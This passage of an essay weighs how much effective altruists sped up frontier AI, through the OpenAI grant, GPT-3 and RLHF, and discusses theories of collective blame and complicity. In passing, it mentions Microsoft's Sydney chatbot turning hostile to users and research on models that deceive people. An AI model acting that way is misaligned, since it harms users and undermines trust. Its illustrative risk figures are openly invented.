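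The 5% was also invented for the example, and a company's focus is hard to measure. A third user, zchuang, thought the grant had already proved worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and that the amount used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the new total after four years.

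### Staff, and the decision to build GPT-3

Greenblatt also gave the highest estimate of EA's effect, in the same thread. He guessed that people at OpenAI with EA or longtermist motives had brought powerful AI forward by "more like 6 months to 3 years". He acknowledged that this was more than other people he talked to believed.

This estimate covers the work staff did, not the effect of the $30 million grant. Greenblatt thought the speed-up from the grant was tiny by comparison, and he added that the grant was not the reason most of these people worked at OpenAI or stayed there. Blaming the grant for three years of acceleration therefore misreads him.

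He gave no calculation for the figure, but there is some evidence for a large effect. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 essay by henryaj, who came to EA around 2013, quotes Karen Hao's account of the decision to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually because they thought that would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. henryaj also credits a small group of effective altruists with discovering scaling laws early, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

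A person with EA ties made a specific decision while colleagues argued for going slower and DeepMind was focused on other work. Without him, GPT-3 could plausibly have arrived a year later. A delay of many years seems less likely, because since 2017 Ilya Sutskever had wanted OpenAI's hardware to grow exponentially, and someone would have put Microsoft's chips to use.

It is also unclear how much of Amodei's influence should be attributed to EA. He had worked on AI at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI, so he might well have pushed for larger models even if he had never encountered EA. Greenblatt's figure covers everyone at OpenAI with EA or longtermist motives, including people who would have worked there anyway. The movement's own effect must be smaller, unless nearly all of them joined because of EA.

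Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early safety research, gave a general reason to expect small effects. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he said he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time, but he was a much larger part of the effort to make it safe. His work would therefore be worth doing even if it sped AI up a little. Someone replied that if safety researchers were right about AI, they must know important things that the rest of the field had got wrong, so they might contribute as much to AI progress as a much larger group. Scaling is a good example, because the people who took it seriously in 2019 had an influence far out of proportion to their numbers.

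That advantage has probably faded now that every large AI company believes in scaling. EA-linked people still join these companies, but each new hire now joins thousands of others. Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character.

### Training models from human feedback

Critics most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the safety research that sped up AI. Christiano (2023) defended his part in that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

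Christiano started this work at OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei was his manager. An early attempt to apply the method to a language model, before Transformers were available, did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team that had developed it as safety research then began using it commercially.

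Christiano still thought the work was worthwhile, because researchers could not test harder ideas, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, until the simple version worked. He expected the method's commercial effect to be small, because companies could get similar results by training a model to imitate good answers. He also thought holding the method back would only have let people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up faster.

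In a footnote he added later, he made a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent, and thought he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both include his work on early language models and on human feedback.

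In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished that anyone could call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

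Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI gave ordinary people a free and easy way to talk to a model. People had not noticed how good these models had become, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would also give enormous shares to Google's leaders, Microsoft's investment, the Transformer and much else, so the shares would total far more than 100%.

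Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he guessed that the extra money would, dollar for dollar, speed up general AI three to five times as much as other AI spending. If at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from human feedback, then by Habryka's estimate that method brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

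They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed it. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that no company focused on capabilities had built a similar system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Because Irving had moved to DeepMind, a team there would not have been fully independent either.

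Two comparisons offer some evidence on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback mattered. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained the next with reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. But OpenAI may also have changed other things, and another commenter objected that average scores on ordinary questions don't show how a model will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it. The second comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became hostile to users soon after its launch in February 2023. Habryka took it as an example of what companies would have had to sell without human feedback. But he relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used the method, and other models trained without it had behaved better, so Microsoft may just have done a poor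 job.

Christiano probably understated in his first answer how much human feedback helped make chatbots fit to release, because a large company will hesitate to launch a product that insults its customers. But that risk also gave others a reason to look for a solution. Christiano was more convinced by the objection that people motivated by safety had helped to train the language models in the first place.

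### Publicity for superintelligence

Nobody in these discussions estimated the effect of publicity, though it may have been the largest. In an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes, Altman said, "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," and recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. When few respectable people discuss an idea, a handful of writers can supply much of what people read about it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were then two of the best-known writers on AGI.

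In 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article, suggests that Altman may have been trolling a man who had cried over the founding of OpenAI. If so, the tweet is a poor basis for an estimate. Altman's earlier recollection is better evidence, because it explains why a small group's writing could matter so much. But he and Shane Legg at DeepMind had both arrived at the idea of building general AI, so some people would have tried to build it without the movement's books and conferences.

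The effect of the early publicity depends on how long the idea would have taken to become respectable without it. ChatGPT made the idea respectable almost overnight. If the Transformer and cheaper chips would have led somebody to a similar product by 2025, the publicity can't have brought general enthusiasm forward by more than about three years. It could still have changed who was ready to take advantage of that enthusiasm.

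### When does a safer company make up for a faster race?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and that one company accounts for 30% of that risk. EA-linked staff make the company 5% safer. The gain is

10% × 30% × 5% = 0.15 percentage points.

Suppose also that each month by which the staff speed up powerful AI leaves the world one month less to prepare, and that each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. A speedup of 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 months would then cancel the gain, and the staff made the world more dangerous overall if they sped AI up by more than that.

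All of these inputs are invented, so it is worth changing them.

| Change to the example | Safety gain (percentage points) | Speed-up that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 1.5 months |
| The company accounts for 10% of the risk | 0.05 | 2 weeks |
| It becomes 1% safer | 0.03 | 9 days |
| It becomes 20% safer | 0.6 | 6 months |
| A lost month adds 0.02 points | 0.15 | 7.5 months |
| A lost month adds 0.5 points | 0.15 | 9 days |
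| The chance of catastrophe is 50% | 0.75 | 7.5 months |
| The chance is 50% and a lost month adds 0.5 points | 0.75 | 1.5 months |

The last row has the same result as the first. If a month of preparation removes a fixed proportion of the risk, here 1%, a higher risk increases the benefit and the harm by the same proportion. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about whether these staff did good.

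Published guesses about the speed-up vary far more than the inputs in the table. The next table shows how large a cut in risk would offset each speed-up if every lost month adds 0.1 points of risk.

| Cause of the speed-up | Whose estimate | Speed-up | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days | About 0.01 |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.09 |
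| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| EA-motivated staff at OpenAI | Greenblatt | 6 months to 3 years | 0.6 to 3.6 |

A gain of 0.15 points would outweigh the lost time under both of Christiano's estimates, but not under either of the other two. So for anyone who thinks lost time is harmful, whether the result is good or bad depends on the size of the speed-up.

Each speed-up has to be weighed against the safety benefits of the same people or product. If the comparison counts everything EA-motivated staff did to accelerate AI, it should also count everything they did for safety, rather than just a 5% improvement from one grant. To offset a six-month speed-up, the staff would have had to make OpenAI 20% safer. A three-year speed-up would add 3.6 points of risk, which is more than OpenAI's entire 3-point share in this example, so the staff would also have had to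 make other companies safer, perhaps by developing methods that those companies adopted.

Greenblatt still guessed that having these people at OpenAI was good on balance. He must think either that they reduced the risk by much more than in this example or that losing a month adds much less than 0.1 points to it.

The second is plausible for the early years. Christiano did not think that bringing the excitement about ChatGPT forward by a week did major harm, because so few people in 2018 were doing anything to reduce the risk. He thought it might even be good, presumably because more people would start to work on the problem. If earlier attention to the risk gains more time for safety work than the speedup takes away, the speedup helps. The argument is weaker for institutions that cannot be hurried. A government that needs five years to build a competent regulator loses a month of that work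 whether AI is sped up by a month in 2018 or in 2026.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if EA had never taken an interest in it, and there was only one OpenAI to study. Separating EA's effect from other causes is also difficult in principle, because several causes can each be necessary. As a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, if two founders could not have started a company without each other, each is responsible for the company's entire impact, and their separate effects add up to twice that impact. An estimate that EA brought AI forward by a year is therefore compatible with an estimate that Google brought it forward by ten, since the figures are not shares of a fixed total.

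Historical records could rule out some of the guesses. Investment offers that OpenAI and Anthropic turned down would help show whether they could have raised money elsewhere. Google's internal plans from 2019 to 2022 would show how close it was to building and selling large language models without pressure from OpenAI. Emails released in lawsuits have already helped. Altman's message about Stability, written before anyone had a reason to defend OpenAI's history, shows what he expected competitors to do.

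Amodei, Christiano and many of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and the company released ChatGPT less than two years later. OpenAI could evidently make progress without them by then, but it may still have needed them in 2018, when it was smaller and its direction was less settled.

Historians could also measure how long it took a team with no former OpenAI staff to match each of OpenAI's advances. That would probably underestimate how much later each advance would have come without OpenAI, because the second team knew it was possible and often how to do it. Leo Szilard, whom henryaj cites as an example, kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction secret in the 1930s, but chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938 without his help. Independent discoveries like theirs are better evidence of what would have happened anyway than later copies are.

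People on both sides say "someone else would have done it" when it suits them. If other researchers would have developed human feedback training a year later, Christiano's team deserves blame only for the harm of having it a year early, and credit only for the safety benefits of that year. Habryka complained that some safety researchers had told him both that others would do the work anyway and that their own doing it mattered. Christiano answered that doing it *earlier* was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem. That is consistent, but the people building products got the same head start.

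Suppose nine-tenths of both the safety gain and the speed-up would have happened anyway. In the first example, the gain falls from 0.15 to 0.015 points. The speed-up falls from three months to nine days, and the harm from it falls from 0.3 to 0.03 points. The staff still did twice as much harm as good. To change that result, their defenders would have to show that the safety work was harder to replace than the work that made AI more powerful. That may well be true of a researcher who studied how models deceive people while colleagues trained the next model. It is much harder to argue for human feedback, because the same work made AI both safer and more powerful.

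## Who is responsible when a movement's ideas are used to justify harm

Even if historians could prove that people with ties to EA brought powerful AI forward by exactly one year, that wouldn't show whether anyone deserves blame. A careful driver can kill a child who runs out from behind a van without having done anything wrong, and driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely.

Arguments about EA often confuse different meanings of "responsible". People are causally responsible for a harm if they helped cause it, and morally responsible if they also deserve blame for it. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to repair a harm or stop it from happening again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that those who caused a problem are sometimes not the ones able to fix it, so this duty can fall on people who did not cause the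 harm. A rich funder with AI experts on its staff could therefore have a duty to make AI safer even if all its past grants were blameless.

Nobody deserves blame for helping to build frontier AI unless building it is wrong. Häggström (2025) argues that it is in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but AI companies have not asked the eight billion people they may be endangering. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying that figure to each new model. If every release carried its own 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

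AI has not caused a catastrophe, so for now the main charge is that people imposed a risk on others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a similar case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which many people drive home drunk and one of them hits somebody. Only that driver is guilty of the injury, but he is not necessarily more at fault than the others. If frontier AI turns out well, its builders may likewise have been lucky.

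### "Someone else would have done it"

EA's idea of counterfactual impact closely resembles the "but-for" test in law, under which a person's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a case that the test handles badly. Two huntsmen independently shoot a third person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither huntsman made a difference to whether the person died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither is responsible. Similarly, someone who stabs a man to death has killed him even if the man had already swallowed a lethal poison.

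If another donor was ready to give OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Open Philanthropy's grant made little difference to OpenAI's growth, but Open Philanthropy still made the grant. Considering whether someone else would fund a project helps a donor decide which grant will do the most good. However, a donor may be responsible for the consequences of its grant even if someone else would have given the money.

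Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, points out that if people were accountable only for harms they made a difference to, nobody would be accountable for the worst harms of modern life, because individuals rarely make a difference to them. A blog post, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes his example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden. A thousand planes took part, and 999 would have killed just as many people, so every airman could truthfully say that his own flight changed nothing. Kutz nevertheless holds people accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally take part. The post does not accuse each airman of homicide, but it would consider him morally defective if he did not care what his group had done.

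Many effective altruists judge acts by their results, so they may reject Kutz's principle. But they can accept a related argument from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who influenced many of them. Parfit argued that an act that does no harm by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. For example, a hundred engineers who each correctly say that the company could manage without them may together be the reason it can train its next model.

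### Can a leaderless movement deserve blame?

Some philosophers think only individuals can deserve blame. H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, when people were debating the guilt of the German nation. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organised groups can be held responsible. List thinks a group qualifies if it can make moral judgments and act on them, can get the information it needs, and controls its own choices. A company or a state can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians caught in a stampede cannot.

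List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would have filled that gap. List adds that such a gap doesn't prove a group is guilty, since sometimes nobody is to blame.

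List and Philip Pettit also argue that a group fit to be held responsible deserves blame when the matter is grave and the group knows it is doing wrong and does it willingly. Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Anthropic could meet these conditions in a particular case. EA as a whole could not, because it has no procedure for making decisions and no member can make commitments for the rest.

Virginia Held has argued that a lack of organisation does not always excuse a group. If strangers watch an attack that they could have stopped together, she holds them responsible for failing to organise themselves to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to another of her examples, in which three passers-by find a man with a bleeding leg in a collapsed building and cannot agree what to do. Any one of them could have tied a tourniquet, so it seems more natural to blame each person than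 the group. This objection works well for that example, but less well for problems that nobody can solve alone.

Effective altruists were also connected through a forum, conferences and coordination meetings, and their main funders knew each other well. They could have agreed, for example, that no EA-linked investor would back a frontier company without an independent estimate of how much the money would speed up AI. Held's argument gives some support for blaming them for not making such rules. But a student who joined a university group in 2019 had no power to arrange this, so the complaint is about the fairly small number of people who ran the funds and the meetings.

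### Helping with someone else's wrong

Aid workers sometimes have to deal with warlords to reach hungry people, and Lepora and Goodin wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) partly with them in mind. Their short summary of the book, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary causal contribution to somebody else's wrong. People who plan and commit a wrong together are full partners in it, which is more than complicity, while keeping company with a wrongdoer without affecting what he does falls short of complicity.

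Another summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, based on how freely they acted and how much they knew. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the size of the person's contribution, and S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. For a bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint, R is zero and so is the blame. If the main wrong scores 0.8 for badness, a supplier who freely and knowingly contributes 0.5 without sharing the purpose has a blame score of 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so good intentions do not reduce the blame to zero.

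Nobody can measure these quantities. Oddly, the formula also does not multiply S by B, so, taken literally, it implies that sharing a petty thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. The formula is mainly useful for showing that coercion and innocent ignorance are complete excuses, while a small contribution is only a partial one.

Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. For example, an aid agency may have to let a warlord take some of the food. They would still want the agency to admit that it is contributing to a wrong. By the same reasoning, someone who joins a frontier AI company as the lesser evil owes others an explanation, even if the choice was right.

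### How far other people's choices are an excuse

Funders and writers can say that other people made the final decision. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic version of this defence. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for the result (*Novus Actus and Beyond*, 2021). Honoré thought people needed such a limit to have achievements of their own. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, the teacher and the doctor. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the role Hart and Honoré gave choice. Their rule therefore describes well how people assign causes, though people could be wrong in how they assign them.

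Applied strictly, the rule would clear almost everyone except the executives who approve each new model. *Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers Feinberg's principle that the more a later act could be expected, the less it relieves the earlier person of responsibility. The article applies this to a British case in which a woman threw acid over her former lover as he slept. He lived in constant pain until doctors in Belgium granted his request for euthanasia. His decision was careful and well informed, but the article argues that she still caused his death because she had given him an overwhelming reason to choose it. Not everyone finds this argument obvious, since the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm.

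Feinberg's principle distinguishes funders from most writers. Someone who donates to a company that openly aims to advance AI has good reason to expect it to do so, but a philosopher can seldom predict which readers will act on an argument, or how.

Blame also depends on intention. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg imagines a man who wants a rival dead. He truthfully tells a violent acquaintance that the rival murdered the acquaintance's partner, and the acquaintance freely decides to take revenge. Blomberg considers both the informant and the killer fully to blame. He also thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong can deserve some blame, though less. If EA-linked donors and writers are to blame for the AI race, it is almost certainly in this weaker way, since nobody has shown that they wanted a dangerous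 race.

### Three relations between an idea and its use

An idea implies an act if anyone who accepts the idea, knows the facts and reasons correctly would have to perform the act. Unlimited expected-value reasoning clearly implies Sam Bankman-Fried's bet on the Earth, so anyone who condemns the bet has to reject or limit that reasoning. Few arguments for building AI are like this. Getting from "prevent human extinction" to "start an AI company" requires predictions about competitors and safety research, and a critic can dispute those predictions while keeping the principle.

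More often, an idea leaves out a safeguard. A sincere person who makes an ordinary mistake, such as overrating their own carefulness, can then easily commit a harmful act that the idea doesn't require. Holden Karnofsky's policy of accepting nine embarrassing failures for one enormous success had no separate limit on grants that might do enormous harm. The people who teach such an idea can foresee the mistake, so they share responsibility for leaving the safeguard out.

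Some people invoke an idea only for its prestige. A useful test for this is whether they would have acted the same way if the idea had never existed. Marc Andreessen would presumably have invested in AI even if nobody had heard of effective altruism. Effective altruists did not cause such an investment, but they may have a duty to object if someone uses their good name to persuade others.

### When a theory defeats itself

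Parfit called a theory directly self-defeating for a group if its members achieve its aims less well when they all follow it successfully. Self-interest is the usual example. If every fisherman catches as many fish as is best for himself, the stock collapses and they all end up poorer. A theory that gives everyone the same aim, such as making the world go as well as possible, cannot fail in this way.

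A moral theory can be indirectly self-defeating, which means that people who try to achieve its aims do worse at achieving them than they would have with other motives. They may miscalculate, deceive themselves, or lose habits such as honesty that do more good than calculation does.

The founding of the AI companies looks a lot like indirect self-defeat. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. If each group followed the rule "build it if you would be more careful than the others", all of them could be sincere and the result could still be four competing companies instead of one.

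Good judgment may not be enough to prevent such harm. Suppose ten groups each consider starting a company that would make the world more dangerous, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising this and holding back. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Parfit did not think indirect self-defeat made a theory false. If trying to do the most good has bad results, the theory gives people a reason to adopt other motives and firmer rules. Effective altruists can therefore accept strict limits on their calculations without giving up their aims. But it is not enough for them to show that a perfect follower of their principles would have done no harm, because they advise real people.

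### "That was not real EA"

A movement can fairly say that its ideas were misused if it had already published a principle against the act and had applied that principle to people it liked. After FTX collapsed, William MacAskill could fairly say that EA's published principles did not allow theft, but he could not fairly deny that the movement had promoted Bankman-Fried and relied on his money.

The defence that someone who caused harm was not a real effective altruist protects the label only if people change its definition afterwards. A movement that counts a donor as a member until he is arrested, and then says he never was one, will never find its own faults.

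Peter Singer credited effective altruists with inspiring the leaders of AI laboratories to call for slower development. If the movement is close enough to those leaders to take credit for their warnings, it is also close enough to share responsibility for some of what they built. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge and then made an EA-style argument for building frontier AI. Anthropic was never an EA organisation, but that doesn't address the charge that EA ideas were used to justify building frontier AI.

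The defence is much stronger for Altman and Andreessen, who showed no commitment to the principles elsewhere. It is also fair when an effective altruist's misconduct is unrelated to the principles, such as speeding on the way to a conference.

### Five questions

Five questions help to decide how much blame a particular person or organisation deserves for a more dangerous AI race.

- Did they cause it?
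- Could they foresee it?
- Could they have prevented it?
- Did they benefit?
- Did they object publicly, and at a cost?

The most important questions about responsibility are whether someone caused the harm, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it. Almost no one can be expected to prevent the whole AI race, so for the question of prevention it is enough that they could have withheld their own contribution.

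According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Janna Thompson points out that benefiting from a harm is not the same as causing it. Someone who gained from the AI race without contributing to it may have a duty to help repair the harm, but does not deserve blame for it. If people gained a lot, that is also a reason to distrust their own accounts of why they acted.

Most philosophers who accept collective responsibility exempt members who fight against their group's wrongdoing. Juha Räikkä disagrees, because a dissenter may still support the system in other ways. Considering what a dissenter has given up partly answers his objection. An employee who resigns has stopped contributing, but a chief executive who calls for a slowdown while training the next model has not.

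| | Funder with a board seat | Member in a capabilities job | Philosopher | Malaria donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused it? | Yes, but people dispute how much | Yes, directly | Perhaps, through readers | No |
| Could foresee it? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Could have prevented their part? | Yes | Yes | Partly, with clearer warnings | Had no real part |
| Benefited? | Gained influence | Pay and often shares | Reputation | No |
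| Objected at a cost? | Only in private, by one account | A few did | Varies | Had little to object to |
| Blame | Considerable | Slight to considerable, depending on the role | Slight | None |

### The funder

Open Philanthropy was an organisation with expert advisers, and it freely chose to make its grant to OpenAI. OpenAI already described its work as advancing the state of the art, so its later decision to build stronger models was highly predictable. The choices of Altman and his colleagues therefore only partly relieve Open Philanthropy of responsibility.

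Open Philanthropy deserves considerable blame, largely because the main text of its published reasons for the OpenAI grant did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI. Karnofsky knew that an organisation worried about AI could make it more dangerous; he had said so about the Singularity Institute five years earlier. Open Philanthropy is at fault whether the grant sped up AI by a day or by most of a year, just as a pilot who skips the fuel check is at fault even if the tank is full. OpenAI's executives deserve more blame, because they ran the company.

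Defenders of the grant, such as Ryan Greenblatt, can reply that the influence it bought may have made the world safer. If funders expect blame for every dangerous company they are involved with, they may also leave those companies' boards to people who care less about safety. If Greenblatt is right, the grant was justified. Failing to examine an obvious danger would then be a much smaller fault, but Open Philanthropy would still owe the public an explanation for it.

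### The member who takes a capabilities job

An effective altruist who joins a frontier company to make its models more powerful is closer to a full partner than to an accomplice, because she adopts the company's plan and carries out part of it. Her work contributes directly to the next model. The replaceability argument may show that she makes little difference, but under Kutz's principle she is still taking part.

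An AI company employee's blame should depend on her role. A senior researcher who pushes for the largest possible training run when colleagues ask for a more gradual one deserves considerable blame, but a junior engineer among thousands deserves only a little. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would disagree. In one of his examples, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and he holds each of them fully responsible, because otherwise they could reduce their blame by inviting more friends. He is right about the boulder, where everyone knows what will happen, but a junior engineer usually knows less about the company's plans and has less control over them.

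Jacob Coxon met the test of objecting despite personal sacrifice when he resigned from Anthropic and warned the public. His resignation ended his contribution to making models more capable and may have helped reduce the danger, but it did not undo the work he had already done.

The best argument against blaming such people is that if every cautious engineer left, the companies might build the same models with staff who ignored the risks. Häggström answers that "someone else will" may explain a behaviour without excusing it. He compares it to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each look after themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. His answer works well against somebody who does routine capabilities work and never raises a concern, but it is much weaker against an employee who uses her position to delay a dangerous release,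 or who decides in advance what would make her leave and keeps to that decision.

### The philosopher

Readers are free to reject a philosopher's argument for building AI sooner, so by Hart and Honoré's rule, a company that acts on the argument is responsible for the result. Under Feinberg's principle, the philosopher can also bear some responsibility if a misreading was easy to predict. For example, readers were likely to quote Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence in favour of acceleration, because its abstract left out his warning about policy.

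Bostrom deserves a little blame for that omission but none for publishing the argument. He did not intend the misuse, and people cannot examine a moral theory properly if philosophers hide its unwelcome implications. A philosopher who personally advised a founder to build, or who saw a company misuse the argument and said nothing, would deserve more blame.

One objection is that this is far too lenient, since a philosopher can have more influence than a thousand engineers. Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence. And if Singer deserves credit for the donors his drowning-child essay inspired, other writers should get blame for the founders they inspired. But Honoré's example of the student applies to good results as well as bad ones, so while Singer deserves some credit, most of it belongs to the people who gave their money. Blaming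 writers heavily would also mean blaming those who warned about AI as much as those who argued for building it faster. Yudkowsky's warnings may have attracted builders, but without them everyone else would have been less prepared.

### The malaria donor

A teacher who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets has not funded AI research or worked on it. Even if she calls herself an effective altruist, she has no vote on what the movement's large funders do. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) distinguishes accomplices who are responsible for an outcome from those whom it merely taints, and argues that nobody is an accomplice without a contributing action. The teacher has taken no such action, so she deserves no blame.

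Jan Narveson, a philosopher who is generally sceptical of collective blame, thinks members bear more responsibility for a group they can freely join and leave. EA is among the easiest groups to leave. But leaving would not slow AI down, and if a teacher who donates to malaria prevention left and also stopped giving, more children would catch malaria.

A critic could say that people who donate to buy malaria nets give effective altruism its good name. The movement's defenders answer complaints about AI by citing the lives that nets have saved, and some students who join because of the nets end up working at AI companies. This causal connection is real but very weak, and a donor could hardly have foreseen it when she set up her monthly payment. Once she knows about it, she may have a small duty to speak up if someone uses her donations to defend an AI policy she opposes. If she gives through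 a general effective altruism fund, she should also check that her money goes to nets.

### What taking responsibility would require

The organisations with the most money and influence can act before agreeing on who deserves blame, and they could start by disclosing more. In 2017 Open Philanthropy named two OpenAI researchers as its technical advisers but did not say how much weight it gave them when it singled out OpenAI. Readers needed to know that to judge whether the advice was independent. Today Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake, and people who recommend AI policies could state what shares they hold.

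Funders should also publish reviews of their largest AI grants on a fixed schedule, perhaps after five and ten years, written by someone they cannot dismiss or punish. Each review should compare what the funder expected with what happened and estimate whether the grant made powerful AI arrive sooner. Some reviews should cover several funders together, because grants that look reasonable individually can add up to an unacceptable result.

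Limits on expected-value reasoning are harder to design. Suppose a grant has a 6% chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a 4% chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. Its expected benefit is

(0.06 × 0.1) − (0.04 × 0.1) = 0.002 percentage points,

which amounts to 160,000 lives out of eight billion. If the two chances are really the other way round, the grant costs 160,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can tell a 6% chance from a 4% chance in such a case. A sensible rule would stop a funder or founder from acting alone when so small an error turns a large benefit into a large harm. They would first have to persuade independent reviewers who have nothing to gain.

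Such a rule would sometimes block projects that would have done good, and refusing to act can also be dangerous, so it should apply only to acts that could do irreversible harm to people who have not agreed to the risk. Asking everyone's permission is impossible, and Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would halt technological progress. He wants voters to decide, after elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue. Until that happens, a founder who expects to do more good than harm still has no permission to risk other people's lives.

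Finally, organisations should disavow arguments they think are wrong. They risk little by condemning fraud after a donor's arrest. A more useful statement would name both the argument and the act, such as "a positive expected value does not entitle a company to risk everyone's lives." No one can speak for the whole movement, so each organisation would have to make its own statement. Those that hope to advise Anthropic's employees on their giving could lose a lot of money by making one, so it would be much better evidence that they meant it.
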